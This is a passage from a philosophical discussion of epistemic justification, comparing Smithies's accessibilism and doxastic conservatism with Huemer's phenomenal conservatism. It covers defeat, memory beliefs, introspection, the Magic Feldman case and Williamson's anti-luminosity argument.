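This gives Smithies a simple account of defeat. New evidence defeats the support that an experience provides for a proposition if adding it makes the proposition less probable than it was on the experience alone. Suppose you learn that someone has left realistic rubber hands around the house, which leaves P(H) before you look at 0.5 but raises P(F) to 0.25. The probability of H after you look is then 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, instead of 0.98. Smithies argues that a global conservative has trouble explaining even ordinary undercutting. Learning that the lights are red doesn't make it seem that the wall *isn't*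 red, so the conservative still has to explain why this information is relevant to whether the wall is red.

The drawback is that a contingent claim about the world, that you will not have a deceptive experience of a cup, must be probable before you have any evidence for it. It was equally probable for Vicki, whose experiences are almost all deceptive. A sceptic will ask why this prior is right and a lower one wrong, and Smithies can only answer that this is how evidence supports belief. He can fairly point out that every probabilistic theory needs some starting probabilities, and that giving F a prior of 0.4 would also be a substantive assumption. But his reply to the sceptic now depends on the prior, so it is less clear that consciousness explains why Ana is entitled to trust her eyes.

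The principle also has to hold for *every* content that an experience could present with force, including the planting dates that the imaginary creature sees. This means that the creature's experiences of dates must already be more likely to be right than wrong before it has learned anything about its own abilities. That is much less obvious for dates than for cups.

### Noticing that you are having an experience

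Moretti's reply to White depends on the difference between having an experience and believing that you have it. McCain and Moretti argue that noticing an experience can stop it from justifying beliefs. Suppose you see a dog on the trail ahead. At first you are presented with a dog. Then you notice that you are having a visual experience of one, and realise that the experience is only a representation and could be wrong. According to McCain and Moretti, the dog then strikes you as something that may or may not be there. The colours and shapes are unchanged, but you now need a further reason to trust the experience.

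If McCain and Moretti are right, phenomenal conservatism fails against scepticism, which is where people most want to use it. A sceptical argument makes you think about your appearances, and once you do, they can no longer justify anything by themselves. McCain and Moretti prefer *phenomenal explanationism*, on which an appearance that there is a dog justifies you in believing it if the presence of a dog is an indispensable part of the best available explanation of the appearance, given your total evidence. Noticing the appearance doesn't change what best explains it. But defenders of this theory have to explain why a dog is a better explanation than a deceptive computer, which is much the same problem as justifying a low prior for F.

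Noticing an experience probably doesn't remove its force. A half-submerged stick still looks bent when you know it is straight, and if the force survives disbelief, it should survive being noticed. Thinking about how experiences can go wrong may make you less confident, but that could be because you are now considering grounds for doubt, not because the dog no longer appears to be there.

McCain and Moretti's earlier argument doesn't depend on what noticing feels like. If the appearance kept its power to justify belief, you could combine "there seems to be a dog" with "there is a dog" and conclude that your appearance was accurate, without checking it. White's calculation suggests a different way to block this reasoning. You can be certain of E and 0.98 confident of H without becoming more confident of not-F than you were before you looked. A conservative who accepts the high prior can therefore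 let the experience keep its power, because the reasoning adds no new support.

Smithies has a special reason to deny that awareness of an experience removes its force. On his theory, fully rational people are always certain what experiences they are having, so if this awareness removed the force, no fully rational person could ever be presented with a dog. If the force remains, noticing the experience does not reduce your justification, since the fact that you were having it already had probability 1.

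### Kelp on defeat

Both theories make defeat depend on what is in your mind. Kelp (2020), in *Internalism, phenomenal conservatism, and defeat*, gives one argument against phenomenal conservatism and another against internalism in general.

The argument against phenomenal conservatism starts with someone to whom it seems that Theresa May is a banana and that their only dining table is both round and square. Conservatives will say that this person has defeaters. Kelp then adds that it also seems to this person that all defeaters for what seems true to them are misleading. On phenomenal conservatism, this extra seeming is a reason to dismiss any defeater, so the person is justified in believing that Theresa May is a banana. But the extra seeming surely doesn't put them in a better position than before.

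A conservative could reply that the sight of a human being where there is supposed to be a banana is also evidence that not all such defeaters are misleading, and that the more forceful seeming should prevail. Kelp makes this reply harder by stipulating that the extra seeming is as good as seemings get and that nothing else the person has bears on it.

Kelp also doubts that a conservative could avoid the problem by requiring seemings to have some further internal feature. Suppose a scientist erases your memory, puts your brain in a vat and makes it seem that you are in bed on a sunny morning. Internalists want these seemings to justify belief. But the scientist could add the seeming about defeaters in the same way, and from your point of view it would be no different from the others.

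Kelp agrees that restricting the principle to perception avoids the problem, because nobody could *see* that all defeaters are misleading. Smithies already accepts this restriction. Kelp objects that it would be a remarkable coincidence if perception and, say, memory each had a different property that let it justify belief, while other seemings had none. Smithies can answer that perception and perceptual memory share one property, presentational force. But his main reason for denying that intuitions have this force is that they would otherwise justify absurd beliefs, so it is not clear how much the appeal to force explains.

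Kelp's argument against internalism applies to both theories. X has taken a drug and falsely believes that they are a doctor about to perform emergency surgery. A real doctor tells X, "You are not a doctor. Please step away from the patient." Because of the drug, X takes the speaker for a notorious drug abuser who disrupts the hospital. Y is a real doctor who hears the same words from such a drug abuser and correctly recognises them as one. Kelp stipulates that X and Y are exactly alike internally. Kelp judges that Y can dismiss the testimony and remain justified, but X can't, because beliefs and apparent memories that come from a drug don't cancel what a knowledgeable doctor says. If Kelp is right, two people can be alike internally but differ in what they are justified in believing.

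An internalist will say that X's apparent memories do justify X in dismissing the testimony. Kelp answers with another case. A drugged man mistakes his Czech flatmate for a Greek lover who wants to sleep with him, and when she says "ne", Czech for "no", he hears the Greek "nai", which means "yes". Kelp thinks her refusal unquestionably defeats his belief. But her refusal makes what he does wrong whatever he has reason to believe, and this moral judgement may be influencing the judgement that his belief is defeated. Kelp also points out that X should later apologise and offer an excuse, not insist on having had excellent reasons. But X owes an apology for taking the drug and endangering a patient, and the excuse Kelp imagines, that X was under the impression that the speaker was a drug abuser, appeals to how things appeared to X.

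The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who is confident about the original vat case. Suppose a technician uses the computer to tell Vicki, truthfully, that her park is a simulation, and she experiences this as a stranger raving on a bench. Norma hears the same words from an actual stranger and reasonably ignores them. Kelp's reasoning about X seems to imply that Vicki, unlike Norma, is no longer justified in believing that she is in a park. Someone who thought the two were equally justified before they heard these words will probably think they still are.

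## Memory and stored belief as evidence

When Ana looks at the cup, Huemer and Smithies can both point to an experience that justifies her belief about it. For most of her beliefs there is no such experience. Ana believes that her name is Ana and that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but she isn't thinking about either, and she may not remember how she learned about Canberra.

### Four problems

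In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies gives four problems for the view that your evidence consists only of facts about your experience:

- *Stored beliefs.* You believe that you have a certain name even while you are thinking about other things. What justifies this belief at those times?
- *Forgotten evidence.* You believe that Washington DC is the capital of the United States, but you can't remember how you came to believe it. What justifies it now?
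- *Stored defeaters.* A friend predicts that you can complete the hike to Precarious Peak. You know that this friend's predictions have been unreliable, but for the moment you can't call this to mind. Why do you still lack justification to believe the prediction?
- *Background beliefs.* An expert and a novice birdwatcher both see a spotted flycatcher, and it seems the same way to both. Only the expert knows that spotted flycatchers look like this. Why does only the expert have justification to believe that the bird is one?

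A theory that counts only present seemings has most trouble with stored beliefs and stored defeaters, because their contents don't seem true to you when you aren't thinking about them. If your friend's prediction seems true and your friend's bad record doesn't come to mind, the global principle implies that you have justification to believe the prediction.

Phenomenal conservatism seems to handle forgotten evidence more easily. If someone asks you what the U.S. capital is, it seems to you that it is Washington, even if you have forgotten how you learned this. Huemer counts this experience as a seeming. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, doubts that such experiences are enough like perception. A remembered fact can enter your conscious reasoning with no special feeling, and seeming to remember that Hannibal was a Carthaginian doesn't present him to you the way seeming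 to see him would. John Pollock had argued that memory is like perception because you can seem to remember something you believe is false. McGrath thinks a simpler explanation is that you may still feel inclined to believe something you believed for years, even after learning that it is false.

A phenomenal conservative might say that being disposed to have a seeming is enough for justification. McGrath replies with an example from Alvin Goldman. You have forgotten your childhood phone number, but you would recognise it at once if someone read it out. Until they do, you have no justification to believe that it was your number, although you are disposed to have an experience that would justify that belief.

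Tucker could answer the birdwatcher example by saying that both people have the same visual image, but the bird seems to be a flycatcher only to the expert. This answer is harder to give for an example in Moon's *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep*. Connie sees Max in a shop, decides that she had better leave before he notices her, and slips out. She knows that Max is a criminal who wants to kill her, but it all happens too fast for her to think about this. Someone with exactly the same conscious states but without that knowledge would be irrational to leave. But if only present seemings count, the two are equally justified.

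### Huemer's 1999 answer

Huemer (1999), in *The Problem of Memory Knowledge*, argues that your justification for a memory belief depends both on the justification you had when you adopted it and on your having retained it through seeming memories. Memory can then preserve a belief's original justification, but it can't make an unjustified belief justified.

Suppose that on Monday Carl reads on a museum's website that the museum is free on Sundays. Dora comes to believe the same thing only because she wants it to be true. By Friday both have forgotten how they came to believe it, and their minds are exactly alike. Huemer held that Carl is justified on Friday, since otherwise we would have to be sceptics about memory. He held that Dora is not, since otherwise the passage of time could make an unjustified belief justified. He concluded that the status of a memory belief "does not supervene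 on the current, intrinsic state of the believer".

This conflicts with accessibilism. On Friday neither Carl nor Dora can tell what happened on Monday, so neither is in a position to know whether their belief is justified. Smithies adds that people will sometimes have justification to believe that a belief is justified when it isn't. When Dora reflects, it seems to her, as it does to Carl, that she has good reason to think the museum is free. By Huemer's later principle, this gives her justification to believe that her belief is justified, although it isn't. Huemer could say that the seeming about her reasons supplies the missing justification. But if present seemings always override the past in this way, what happened on Monday makes no difference.

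The 1999 theory also conflicts with Huemer's later views. His 2006 principle implies that Carl and Dora should take the same attitude on Friday, since everything seems the same to them, yet the 1999 theory implies that only Carl should keep the belief. On the 1999 theory, someone who had both a well-formed and a badly formed belief, and couldn't tell them apart, would have to make the Absurd Speech. In 1999 Huemer also denied that a memory experience provides new foundational justification, whereas his 2001 principle implies that any seeming does, including Dora's.

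McGrath thinks the early theory is wrong about what you should believe. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believed him despite having good reason to doubt him. The belief is false (Hannibal fought in the second) and you shouldn't have formed it. But you have forgotten where it came from, and from your present point of view it is no different from your other beliefs about ancient history. McGrath thinks it is rational to keep it, since dropping it and not the others would be arbitrary.

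Some philosophers would say that you are blameless but not justified. Frise (2023) reports several arguments for this view in *Epistemological Problems of Memory*. Thomas Senor argues that if forgetting your good evidence doesn't reduce your justification, forgetting your reasons for doubt shouldn't increase it. Thomas Kelly describes two people who work through a long piece of reasoning and end in the same mental state, though one of them made a serious mistake on the way. The one who made the mistake is plausibly less justified.

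McGrath later distinguished historical justification from justification to retain a belief in *The justification of memory beliefs*. Dora could lack the first and have the second. Smithies can say something similar, because he accepts that *doxastic* justification depends on what caused you to hold the belief, and so can depend on the past. Dora's belief can therefore be badly based even if she and Carl have the same *propositional* justification. Huemer's verdict about Dora is plausible as a criticism of how she came to her belief, but much less plausible as advice about what she should believe on Friday.

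### Doxastic conservatism

Smithies solves the four problems with *doxastic conservatism*, the principle that believing that p gives you some defeasible justification to believe that p. The fact that you believe Washington is the capital makes it probable that it is, whether or not you are thinking about Washington or remember learning this. Your belief that your friend has been unreliable is part of your evidence even when you can't call it to mind, so it can defeat the prediction. The expert birdwatcher's evidence includes a belief about flycatchers that the novice doesn't have.

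This principle is incompatible with strong phenomenal conservatism, because a belief is not a seeming. It fits accessibilism, because it refers only to your present beliefs. It implies that Carl and Dora have the same justification on Friday.

Other philosophers defend a version of the principle on which having believed something gives you reason to keep believing it. In Frise's problem case for this version, Ric has many justified stored beliefs, and a demon creates Vic, who is mentally identical to him. When Vic first exists, he has no past beliefs to justify his present ones, but a moment later he does, although nothing in his mind has changed. On Smithies's version, Vic's beliefs have their support from the start.

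In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz considers people whose evidence gets worse over time. He argues that they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, since dropping them would foreseeably make their beliefs less accurate. He concludes that rationality doesn't always require people to proportion their beliefs to their evidence. Smithies can often agree that they should keep these beliefs without accepting that conclusion, because he counts the retained belief as evidence.

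David Christensen objects that conservatism is biased towards your own opinions. McGrath replies that the principle can rest on a general presumption that beliefs are well formed, which also gives you some reason to trust other people's beliefs once you know about them.

### Beliefs as dispositions to judge

Doxastic conservatism fits the rest of Smithies's theory only if, as he claims, beliefs are just dispositions to make conscious judgements. He also holds that each such judgement has its own distinctive feel.

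Smithies argues for his account of belief with two cases, adapted from Stephen Stich, about a rule of grammar. In both, you believe that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken. In the first case, you are disposed to judge that the rule is correct, but you don't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. In the second, you represent the rule only unconsciously, but you still conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks both patterns are irrational. He infers that rational norms apply to a state because you can consciously judge its content to be true, not because it combines with your other beliefs in inference.

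Malmgren replies that Smithies has not described the cases fully enough. In the first, something may be blocking an inference you would otherwise make, and your belief could still be the kind of state that combines with others. If your mind isn't built to make the inference, it is not clear that you are irrational, because rationality doesn't require you to rebuild your mind. Malmgren also finds it implausible that you could believe something, rather than merely want or hope for it, if you had no tendency to adjust your view in response to evidence. She finds no feeling that belongs to judgement itself, only feelings such as surprise or relief that sometimes come with it.

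Smithies can't easily object to Malmgren's appeal to blocking, because he needs it too. In the Precarious Peak example, you wouldn't judge that your friend is unreliable if the question came up now. If you still believe it, something must be blocking your disposition to judge it. Conversely, you would judge that the phone number was yours if someone read it out, but it seems wrong to say that you believed this all along. So we can't reliably tell what you believe from what you would judge if asked, and Smithies needs a further account of which dispositions are beliefs.

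Malmgren's point about evidence also matters for doxastic conservatism. It is natural to think that believing something makes it probable because people's beliefs usually reflect evidence they have had, and McGrath's presumption that beliefs are well formed relies on this. But on Smithies's account, responding to evidence is not part of what a belief is, so he has to say that a bare disposition to judge that p makes p probable. He agrees that a conscious judgement, which lacks presentational force, can't justify its content as seeing does. It is hard to see why a mere disposition to make that judgement should justify believing p independently of any other grounds.

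### Believing your way over the threshold

McGrath discusses two objections that Richard Foley raised in 1983 and Huemer repeated in 1999. They are easier to see with some invented figures. Suppose that you have justification to believe something only if its evidential probability is at least 0.90. Your evidence makes it 0.88 probable that tomorrow's bus strike will go ahead, so you shouldn't believe that it will. You believe it anyway, and believing it adds 0.03:

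0.88 + 0.03 = 0.91.

You now have justification for a belief that you shouldn't have formed. This is the *conversion* objection. The *boost* objection is that even if your evidence had already been good enough, at 0.95 say, believing would have raised the probability to 0.98 without your learning anything about the strike. Making the increase smaller doesn't help, because if believing always adds some amount d, you can still convert any proposition whose probability is below 0.90 by no more than d.

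The calculation assumes that believing always adds something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, Kevin McCain follows Richard Feldman in denying that new evidence always adds to what you already have, because it can be redundant. If you can read a thermometer yourself, hearing a friend read it out may give you no more reason to believe that it is 20 degrees. Let E be your original evidence and B the fact that you believe that the strike will go ahead. If you still have E, and you remember that you formed the belief because of E and nothing else, then

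P(strike | E and B) = P(strike | E) = 0.88.

This is a good reply for Smithies, because doxastic conservatism implies only that believing something gives it some default support, not that this support adds to all your other evidence. If you later forget E, B is no longer redundant and could make the strike probable enough to believe. That is still a conversion, but forgetting causes it, as in the Hannibal example, and McGrath finds this kind unobjectionable.

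Ted Poston replies instead that believing something gives you justification for it only when you have no evidence for or against it. According to the encyclopedia, you might then be justified in asserting "p, but I have no evidence for p", which sounds incoherent. Smithies avoids that result by counting the belief as evidence, although "my evidence is that I believe it" doesn't sound much better.

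### Rain in Shanghai

Teng's *Comments on Declan Smithies’ The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2022) gives a case in which the belief doesn't duplicate any other evidence. Wishful thinking makes you believe that it is raining in Shanghai. Your total evidence is neutral about this, the belief coheres with your other beliefs, and you don't know that it came from a wish. Teng judges that the belief is unjustified and gives you no justification at all. Smithies replies to cases of this kind that an unjustified belief does provide justification, but that whatever makes the belief unjustified also defeats that justification. Teng sees nothing in the Shanghai case that could be the defeater.

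The obvious candidate for a defeater is the belief's wishful origin, but on Smithies's theory that origin is not part of your evidence, just as the origin of Jill's experience is not part of hers. McGrath suggests that you can also lose justification when an ordinary person could easily construct a defeater from what they already have in mind, and that wanting to believe something might provide material for one. But wanting rain is weak evidence that your belief came from that desire, since farmers often want rain and can still tell when it is raining.

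A better candidate is that you don't remember any source for the belief. You could only have learned recently that it is raining in Shanghai *now*, and people usually remember for an hour or two that they checked the weather or talked to someone there. If you remember nothing like that, you have good reason to think you never found out. This is an undercutting defeater. It isn't evidence against rain, so your evidence about the weather can still be neutral, as Teng requires. Christensen's example of a coin that lands out of sight is similar. If you simply decide that it landed tails, your belief has no evidential force because you know you haven't looked.

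Smithies needs this kind of defeater for Norman and Susan too. Doxastic conservatism implies that their beliefs provide some justification, so he can say that neither is justified only if that justification is defeated. Norman, for instance, can notice that nobody told him where the President is today.

The defeater disappears when the belief is old. Suppose that twenty years ago a wish made you believe that it rained in Shanghai on your grandparents' wedding day. You wouldn't expect to remember where you learned this, so not remembering means little. Smithies then has to say that you have as much justification as someone who heard it from the grandparents and has also forgotten the source. This matches the verdict in Dora's case, and it is reasonable if the question is what you should believe now. But Smithies's reply to Teng then works only for people who would expect to remember a source.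 Someone who had never thought about how people learn things might have no defeater even for a belief formed a minute ago.

### The dreamless sleeper

Moon uses sleep to test theories on which only your present mental states can justify your beliefs. Tim, a first-year student, considers the law of noncontradiction for the first time. It seems clearly true, he comes to believe it, and he falls asleep. At two o'clock he is in dreamless sleep and has no experiences. Most philosophers would say that he still has justified beliefs, for instance about his own name. Moon argues that if he does, evidentialists must say that these beliefs are based on evidence. If only his mental states at two o'clock matter, he must have this evidence at two o'clock. And if all evidence ultimately consists of experiences, he must be having an experience then, but he isn't.

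Smithies can easily handle the law of noncontradiction, because on his theory logical truths have probability 1 on any evidence. Tim's belief about his name is a better test. On the global principle, Tim has no justification for this belief or for anything else while he sleeps, because nothing seems true to him then. A global conservative could accept this and say that we speak loosely when we credit sleepers with knowledge. Moon replies that people who say a door sensor "knows" you walked through would take it back when pressed, but nobody would take back the claim that a sleeping man knows his own name. It would also be odd if Tim regained thousands of justified beliefs on waking, since he isn't thinking about most of them then either. If the conservative says that those beliefs aren't justified when he is awake either, it is hard to explain why it was reasonable for Connie to leave the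 shop. Moon now thinks that unconscious beliefs don't help to justify conscious ones, but he expects most evidentialists to find this hard to accept.

Huemer's 1999 theory can appeal to the time when Tim learned his name. It is less clear how the theory explains his justification for *retaining* the belief while he sleeps, since he has no seeming memories then.

Smithies can deny that all evidence ultimately consists of experiences, because Tim's dispositions to judge persist through the night. Moon objects that a disposition to have an experience has no content, so it can't be evidence. This objection is weak against Smithies, because he identifies the disposition with the belief, and the belief has content. Moon also objects that Tim's belief doesn't seem to be based on any such disposition. Identifying the belief with the disposition makes this problem worse, because most philosophers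 think a belief is based on something only if that thing causes it, and a belief can't cause itself.

Smithies could reply, with McGrath, that people do not usually keep a belief by basing it on evidence. He would then need another account of when a stored belief is doxastically justified, and the natural one is that this depends on how the person formed and kept it. He could still hold that Carl and Dora have equal reason to believe that the museum is free, but he would have adopted much of Huemer's 1999 theory to explain what is wrong with Dora's belief.

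## Introspection as a source of evidence

Smithies counts both your experiences and your stored beliefs as evidence, and accessibilism requires that it be certain which of them you have. Huemer's view doesn't require this certainty, but a phenomenal conservative still has to say what justifies Ana in believing that there *seems* to her to be a cup on her desk.

### Inner seemings and the simple theory

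For a global phenomenal conservative, introspection works like perception, so Ana needs a second, introspective seeming to justify her in believing that she is having a visual seeming. On Smithies's simple theory, having the visual experience is enough to justify her in believing that she has it, and this justification does not depend on the experience's presentational force.

Smithies, in *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, argues that introspective justification is infallible because its source is what the belief is about. You can't have introspective justification to believe that you are in pain unless you are in pain. He also thinks nothing can defeat it. David Armstrong imagined a brain technician who tells you, on neural evidence, that you are wrong to think you seem to see something green. If you do seem to see green, Smithies says, your experience outweighs the technician's word.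 If you don't, you had no introspective justification to lose. This fits his use of probability, since a proposition that already has probability 1 keeps that probability when you learn something your evidence left open.

The simple theory doesn't imply that people always know what they are experiencing. Smithies mentions a footballer who doesn't notice the pain of an injury until the game is over. The footballer has justification all along to believe that he is in pain, but he is too distracted to use it.

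Other philosophers hold intermediate views. BonJour thinks a conscious pain contains an infallible awareness of itself, but that you can still make a mistake when you express this awareness in a judgement. In *Renewed Acquaintance*, Gertler (2012) defends the view that people know the felt qualities of their experiences by being acquainted with them.

### Shoemaker's two shifts of attention

Smithies's main argument against inner seemings comes from an exercise devised by Sydney Shoemaker. You hold up your hands about a foot apart and a foot in front of your face, and shift your attention from one hand to the other. Then you shift your attention from your visual *experience* of the first hand to your visual experience of the second. Shoemaker asks whether you did anything different the second time.

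Smithies agrees with Shoemaker that the only difference is in what you were thinking about. When you attend to your left hand, your attention explains how you can think about that hand. But attending to your experience of the hand just is thinking about the experience, so it can't explain how you can think about the experience. Smithies concludes that no inner representation stands between an experience and your thoughts about it the way vision stands between your hand and your thoughts about your hand.

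The exercise does suggest that introspection is unlike vision, but Huemer doesn't need the two to be alike in this respect. When it seems obvious to you that 1 + 2 = 3, you don't first attend to the sum and then think about it, yet Huemer counts this intuition as a seeming. He could say that introspective seemings likewise occur only when you think about your experience. The drawback is that Ana, who is absorbed in looking at the cup, has no justification yet to believe that she is having an experience of one. This drawback is minor if she gets the justification as soon as she considers the question.

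### Pain and the seeming of pain

A conservative who wants Ana to have this justification already could say that every experience also presents itself. When it seems to Ana that there is a cup, it would thereby also seem to her that she has this seeming. In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies objects that this leads to a regress. If every seeming must itself seem to occur, then it must also seem to Ana that it seems to her that it seems to her that there is a cup, and so on without end, but nobody has seemings with contents of unlimited complexity. Smithies also denies that these all describe a single seeming, because the first is about a cup and the rest are about how things seem.

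Huemer's idea that a pain may be its own appearance could prevent a regress of appearances. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* describes the pain as a state that refers to itself. If so, the appearance of pain does not need to appear to you in a further state, because that state would just be the pain again. Longer descriptions, such as "the appearance of the appearance of pain", would still refer to the same pain.

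This is more plausible for pain than for Ana's visual experience, because a visual experience of a cup seems to be about the cup and not about itself. A conservative would have to say it is about both. Smithies sees no good reason to believe this except that it would rescue phenomenal conservatism. But BonJour, who rejects phenomenal conservatism, thinks conscious states have a built-in awareness of themselves, so the idea has some independent appeal.

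Huemer does not clearly extend the suggestion far enough to cover Ana's case. He says that appearance and reality can differ for abstract objects, and perhaps for the *contents* of mental states. Whether it seems to Ana that there is a cup or a bowl is a matter of content. On Huemer's view, she might therefore have a justified but false belief about which of the two there seems to be.

### Justified mistakes about your own mind

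Huemer thinks people can make justified mistakes about their own mental states, and he uses this to argue against BonJour. Suppose you are in a mental state with one feature but judge that it has a different one instead, and you have no reason to suspect a mistake. BonJour agrees that your belief is justified, and says the infallible awareness built into the state justifies it. Huemer asks how awareness of a feature the state has could justify you in attributing one it lacks.

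Huemer's example of a mistaken introspective belief comes from the philosophy of language. Before Saul Kripke's work on necessity, many philosophers thought they had the intuition that water might not have been H₂O. According to a common account, they were wrong about which intuition they had. They actually had the intuition that the *watery stuff*, whatever looks and behaves like water, might not have been H₂O. Their awareness of this intuition couldn't make it probable that they had the one about water, and would rule that out if an intuition can have only one content. Huemer concludes that their belief about which intuition they had was justified because it *seemed* to them that they had the intuition about water. He then argues that correct introspective beliefs have the same kind of justification as mistaken ones, so seemings must justify them too.

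The argument works against BonJour because both philosophers accept that the mistaken belief is justified. Smithies does not accept this, and in *On the Unreliability of Introspection* he distinguishes two kinds of error. In a *brute error*, you base a false belief properly on evidence that supports it, as Vicki does in her vat. In a *basing error*, you fail to base your belief properly on your evidence. He argues that all errors of introspection are basing errors.

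Smithies gives the example of an initiation trick. Someone threatens you with a red-hot poker, then touches your neck with an ice cube, and you mistake the mildly unpleasant feeling of cold for intense, painful heat. He says you have justification to believe that your neck feels cold, but you fail to use it. He adds that nobody would blame you, and that your belief may be reasonable by ordinary standards that allow for human limitations. The discussion of logic covers whether he is entitled to a separate, ideal standard.

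This verdict is strict because it overrides your other evidence. You saw the poker and heard the threat, so just before the touch it might have been 0.99 probable that you were about to feel burning. On Smithies's theory, this probability falls to 0 when the ice touches you, because it is then certain that you feel cold. What you saw and heard no longer gives any support to the belief that you feel burning, although you have not noticed any change in what it supports.

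Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, objects with an example about two groups. Party A thinks we constantly feel our feet in our shoes. Party B thinks we experience only what we are attending to, and so usually don't feel our feet at all. Both have introspected as carefully and honestly as humans can, and Party B happens to be right. Smithies has to say that only Party B has introspective justification, although the only difference between the parties is that one is right.

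Smithies replied in discussion that Party B may have only propositional justification. Schwitzgebel answers that neither party would then have a justified belief, so both would be like people who read tea leaves. Smithies also suggested that Party B is justified by ideal standards. Schwitzgebel compares Party B to a woman who believed Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it because she had an inflated opinion of Fermat. An ideal mind would have been justified in believing the theorem, but it is more helpful to say that she was not.

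Schwitzgebel also objects that Smithies makes introspection infallible by definition. If "introspective justification" means justification that comes from the experience your belief is about, then nobody can have it for a false belief, even if our opinions about our experience were wild guesses and people who reported pain were as likely to be tasting jellybeans. This is a fair criticism of the claim that introspective justification is infallible. But phenomenal accessibilism also implies that *nothing else* can justify a false belief about your present experience. That claim isn't true by definition, and the poker example makes it hard to accept.

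### Magic Feldman

Smithies needs an argument for the simple theory that doesn't assume accessibilism. In *A Simple Theory of Introspection* he argues only that if you can always tell what you have justification to believe, the simple theory best explains how. *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* gives a more direct argument, based on an example that Richard Feldman published in 2003.

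Feldman imagined "Magic Feldman", a short philosophy professor with a keen interest in basketball and a remarkable imagination. While teaching a class, Magic Feldman has exactly the beliefs that the basketball star Magic Johnson has during a game. The beliefs fit together, but they are irrational because they have nothing to do with what he sees and hears. Feldman concluded that coherence among beliefs is not enough to justify them.

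Smithies adds that Magic Feldman's beliefs about his own experience are wrong too. It seems to him that he is in a classroom, but he believes that it seems to him that he is on a basketball court. On the global principle, this belief is justified if it introspectively seems true to him, strongly enough and on balance. Smithies argues that it can't be:

1. Suppose that Magic Feldman's belief about how things seem to him is rational. What should he believe about where he is?
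2. He shouldn't believe that he is teaching. He would then have a belief that he thinks he shouldn't have, since he thinks nothing seems that way to him.
3. He shouldn't believe that he is playing basketball, because his experience presents a classroom.
4. He shouldn't suspend judgement, because that would fit neither his experience nor his beliefs about it.
5. So he has no rational way to answer the question, and the supposition is false.

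A phenomenal conservative could reject the supposition by denying that anyone could have this combination of seemings. Smithies replies that seemings are neither rational nor irrational, so rationality does not limit which of them can occur together. Human psychology may limit this, but a creature with a different psychology could still have the combination.

Step 2 requires Magic Feldman to have an opinion about what he ought to believe. Someone who had never thought about what he ought to believe could believe both that he was teaching and that it didn't seem that way, without thinking that either belief was improper. Smithies can stipulate that Magic Feldman is more reflective. The step also assumes that you can't rationally hold a belief that you think you shouldn't hold. Huemer accepts something close to this, and the discussion of higher-order evidence covers whether he can explain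 it.

Step 3 relies on weak phenomenal conservatism. Teng points out that someone could accept the simple theory but deny that experiences justify belief in what they present, in which case this argument would give them no support for the simple theory. Huemer can't make that reply, but he can say that Magic Feldman has to take introspective seemings into account too. If it clearly seems to Magic Feldman that he is having experiences of a basketball court, he can reason that he is probably on one. He has to weigh this reasoning against the sight of the classroom, and under the global principle he should go by whichever is stronger on balance. So if he concludes that he is playing basketball, he isn't ignoring how things seem to him.

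The last step assumes that a person whose beliefs have all been rational so far will always have a rational option. But that person might reach what Tucker calls a "dead end", in which belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement are all irrational. Magic Feldman might have reached one without making any mistake. Smithies would have to show that this can't happen, and the example alone doesn't show it.

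A conservative can also accept the result. Descartes's demon can deceive a perfectly rational person about the whole external world, so perhaps a demon could do the same with introspection. Huemer already thinks that some false introspective beliefs are justified, and his principle sets no limit on how many. Smithies finds it absurd that a man who is looking at a room full of students could be fully rational in believing that he is playing basketball and that this is how things seem to him. Schwitzgebel, who has little sympathy for the simple theory, nonetheless grants that there is some difference here. A demon who controls what your senses tell you can leave your reasoning perfect, but it isn't obvious how a demon could corrupt your introspective judgements in the same way. (Real patients who are blind but insist that they can see suggest that very large errors do occur, though not that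 they are rational.)

Magic Feldman's state of mind is hard to imagine, so when we judge him irrational, we may really be judging more familiar people who ignore what is in front of them. The argument also applies to much smaller errors. In the initiation trick, your neck feels cold and you believe that it feels hot. Whether you conclude that something cold or something hot is touching you, your conclusion conflicts with either your experience or your beliefs about it, as in steps 2 and 3. If the argument is sound, you are irrational too, but this is much harder to believe of you than of Magic Feldman.

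### From cold to warm

Even if Smithies is right that Magic Feldman is irrational, accessibilism requires the stronger claim that you can *always* know what you are experiencing. Timothy Williamson's anti-luminosity argument, published in 2000, is meant to show that this claim is false.

Suppose that Ana feels cold at six in the morning, warms up very slowly, and feels warm at noon. All morning she does everything she can to tell whether she feels cold. Divide the six hours into 21.6 million milliseconds, so that she can't tell how she feels at one moment from how she feels at the next. The argument then goes as follows:

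1. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever Ana feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does. Since she is doing everything she can to find out, she knows it.
2. If Ana knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at the next moment.
3. So if feeling cold is luminous, then whenever Ana feels cold at one moment, she also feels cold at the next.
4. Ana feels cold at six.
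5. So if feeling cold is luminous, Ana feels cold at noon. But at noon she feels warm.

Williamson concludes that feeling cold isn't luminous. Similar examples would show the same for pain, seeming to see red, and almost any other condition that can end gradually.

Williamson supports step 2, the least obvious step, with the idea that you know something only if you couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Ana's confidence can't change much in a millisecond. If she stopped feeling cold at the next moment, she would still be almost as confident that she felt cold, and she would be wrong. Her confidence a millisecond earlier would then be too unreliable to count as knowledge. The argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time, but step 2 rests on the claim about knowledge, not on the vagueness of the word "cold". Williamson even assumes an exact moment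 at which Ana stops feeling cold.

Phillips (2024), in *Luminosity and the Phenomenal*, describes a popular reply that Selim Berker has developed. Perhaps a person who has done everything possible to decide whether she feels cold will believe that she feels cold only if she does. Ana's belief would then disappear at the same moment as the feeling, and she would never be wrong. Amia Srinivasan, who defends Williamson's premise in *Are we luminous?*, answers that misplaced confidence can prevent knowledge even when it is too weak to count as belief. Defenders of luminosity could say that Ana's confidence also drops at the exact moment the feeling stops, but human brains are unlikely to be that precise.

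Some philosophers explain the connection between a feeling and the belief about it by saying that the feeling is part of the belief, so you can't have the belief without the feeling. Phillips objects that someone with such a belief would not understand what it implied or ruled out. If you thought "I feel like *this*," you couldn't be wrong, but you also couldn't conclude that you don't feel warm.

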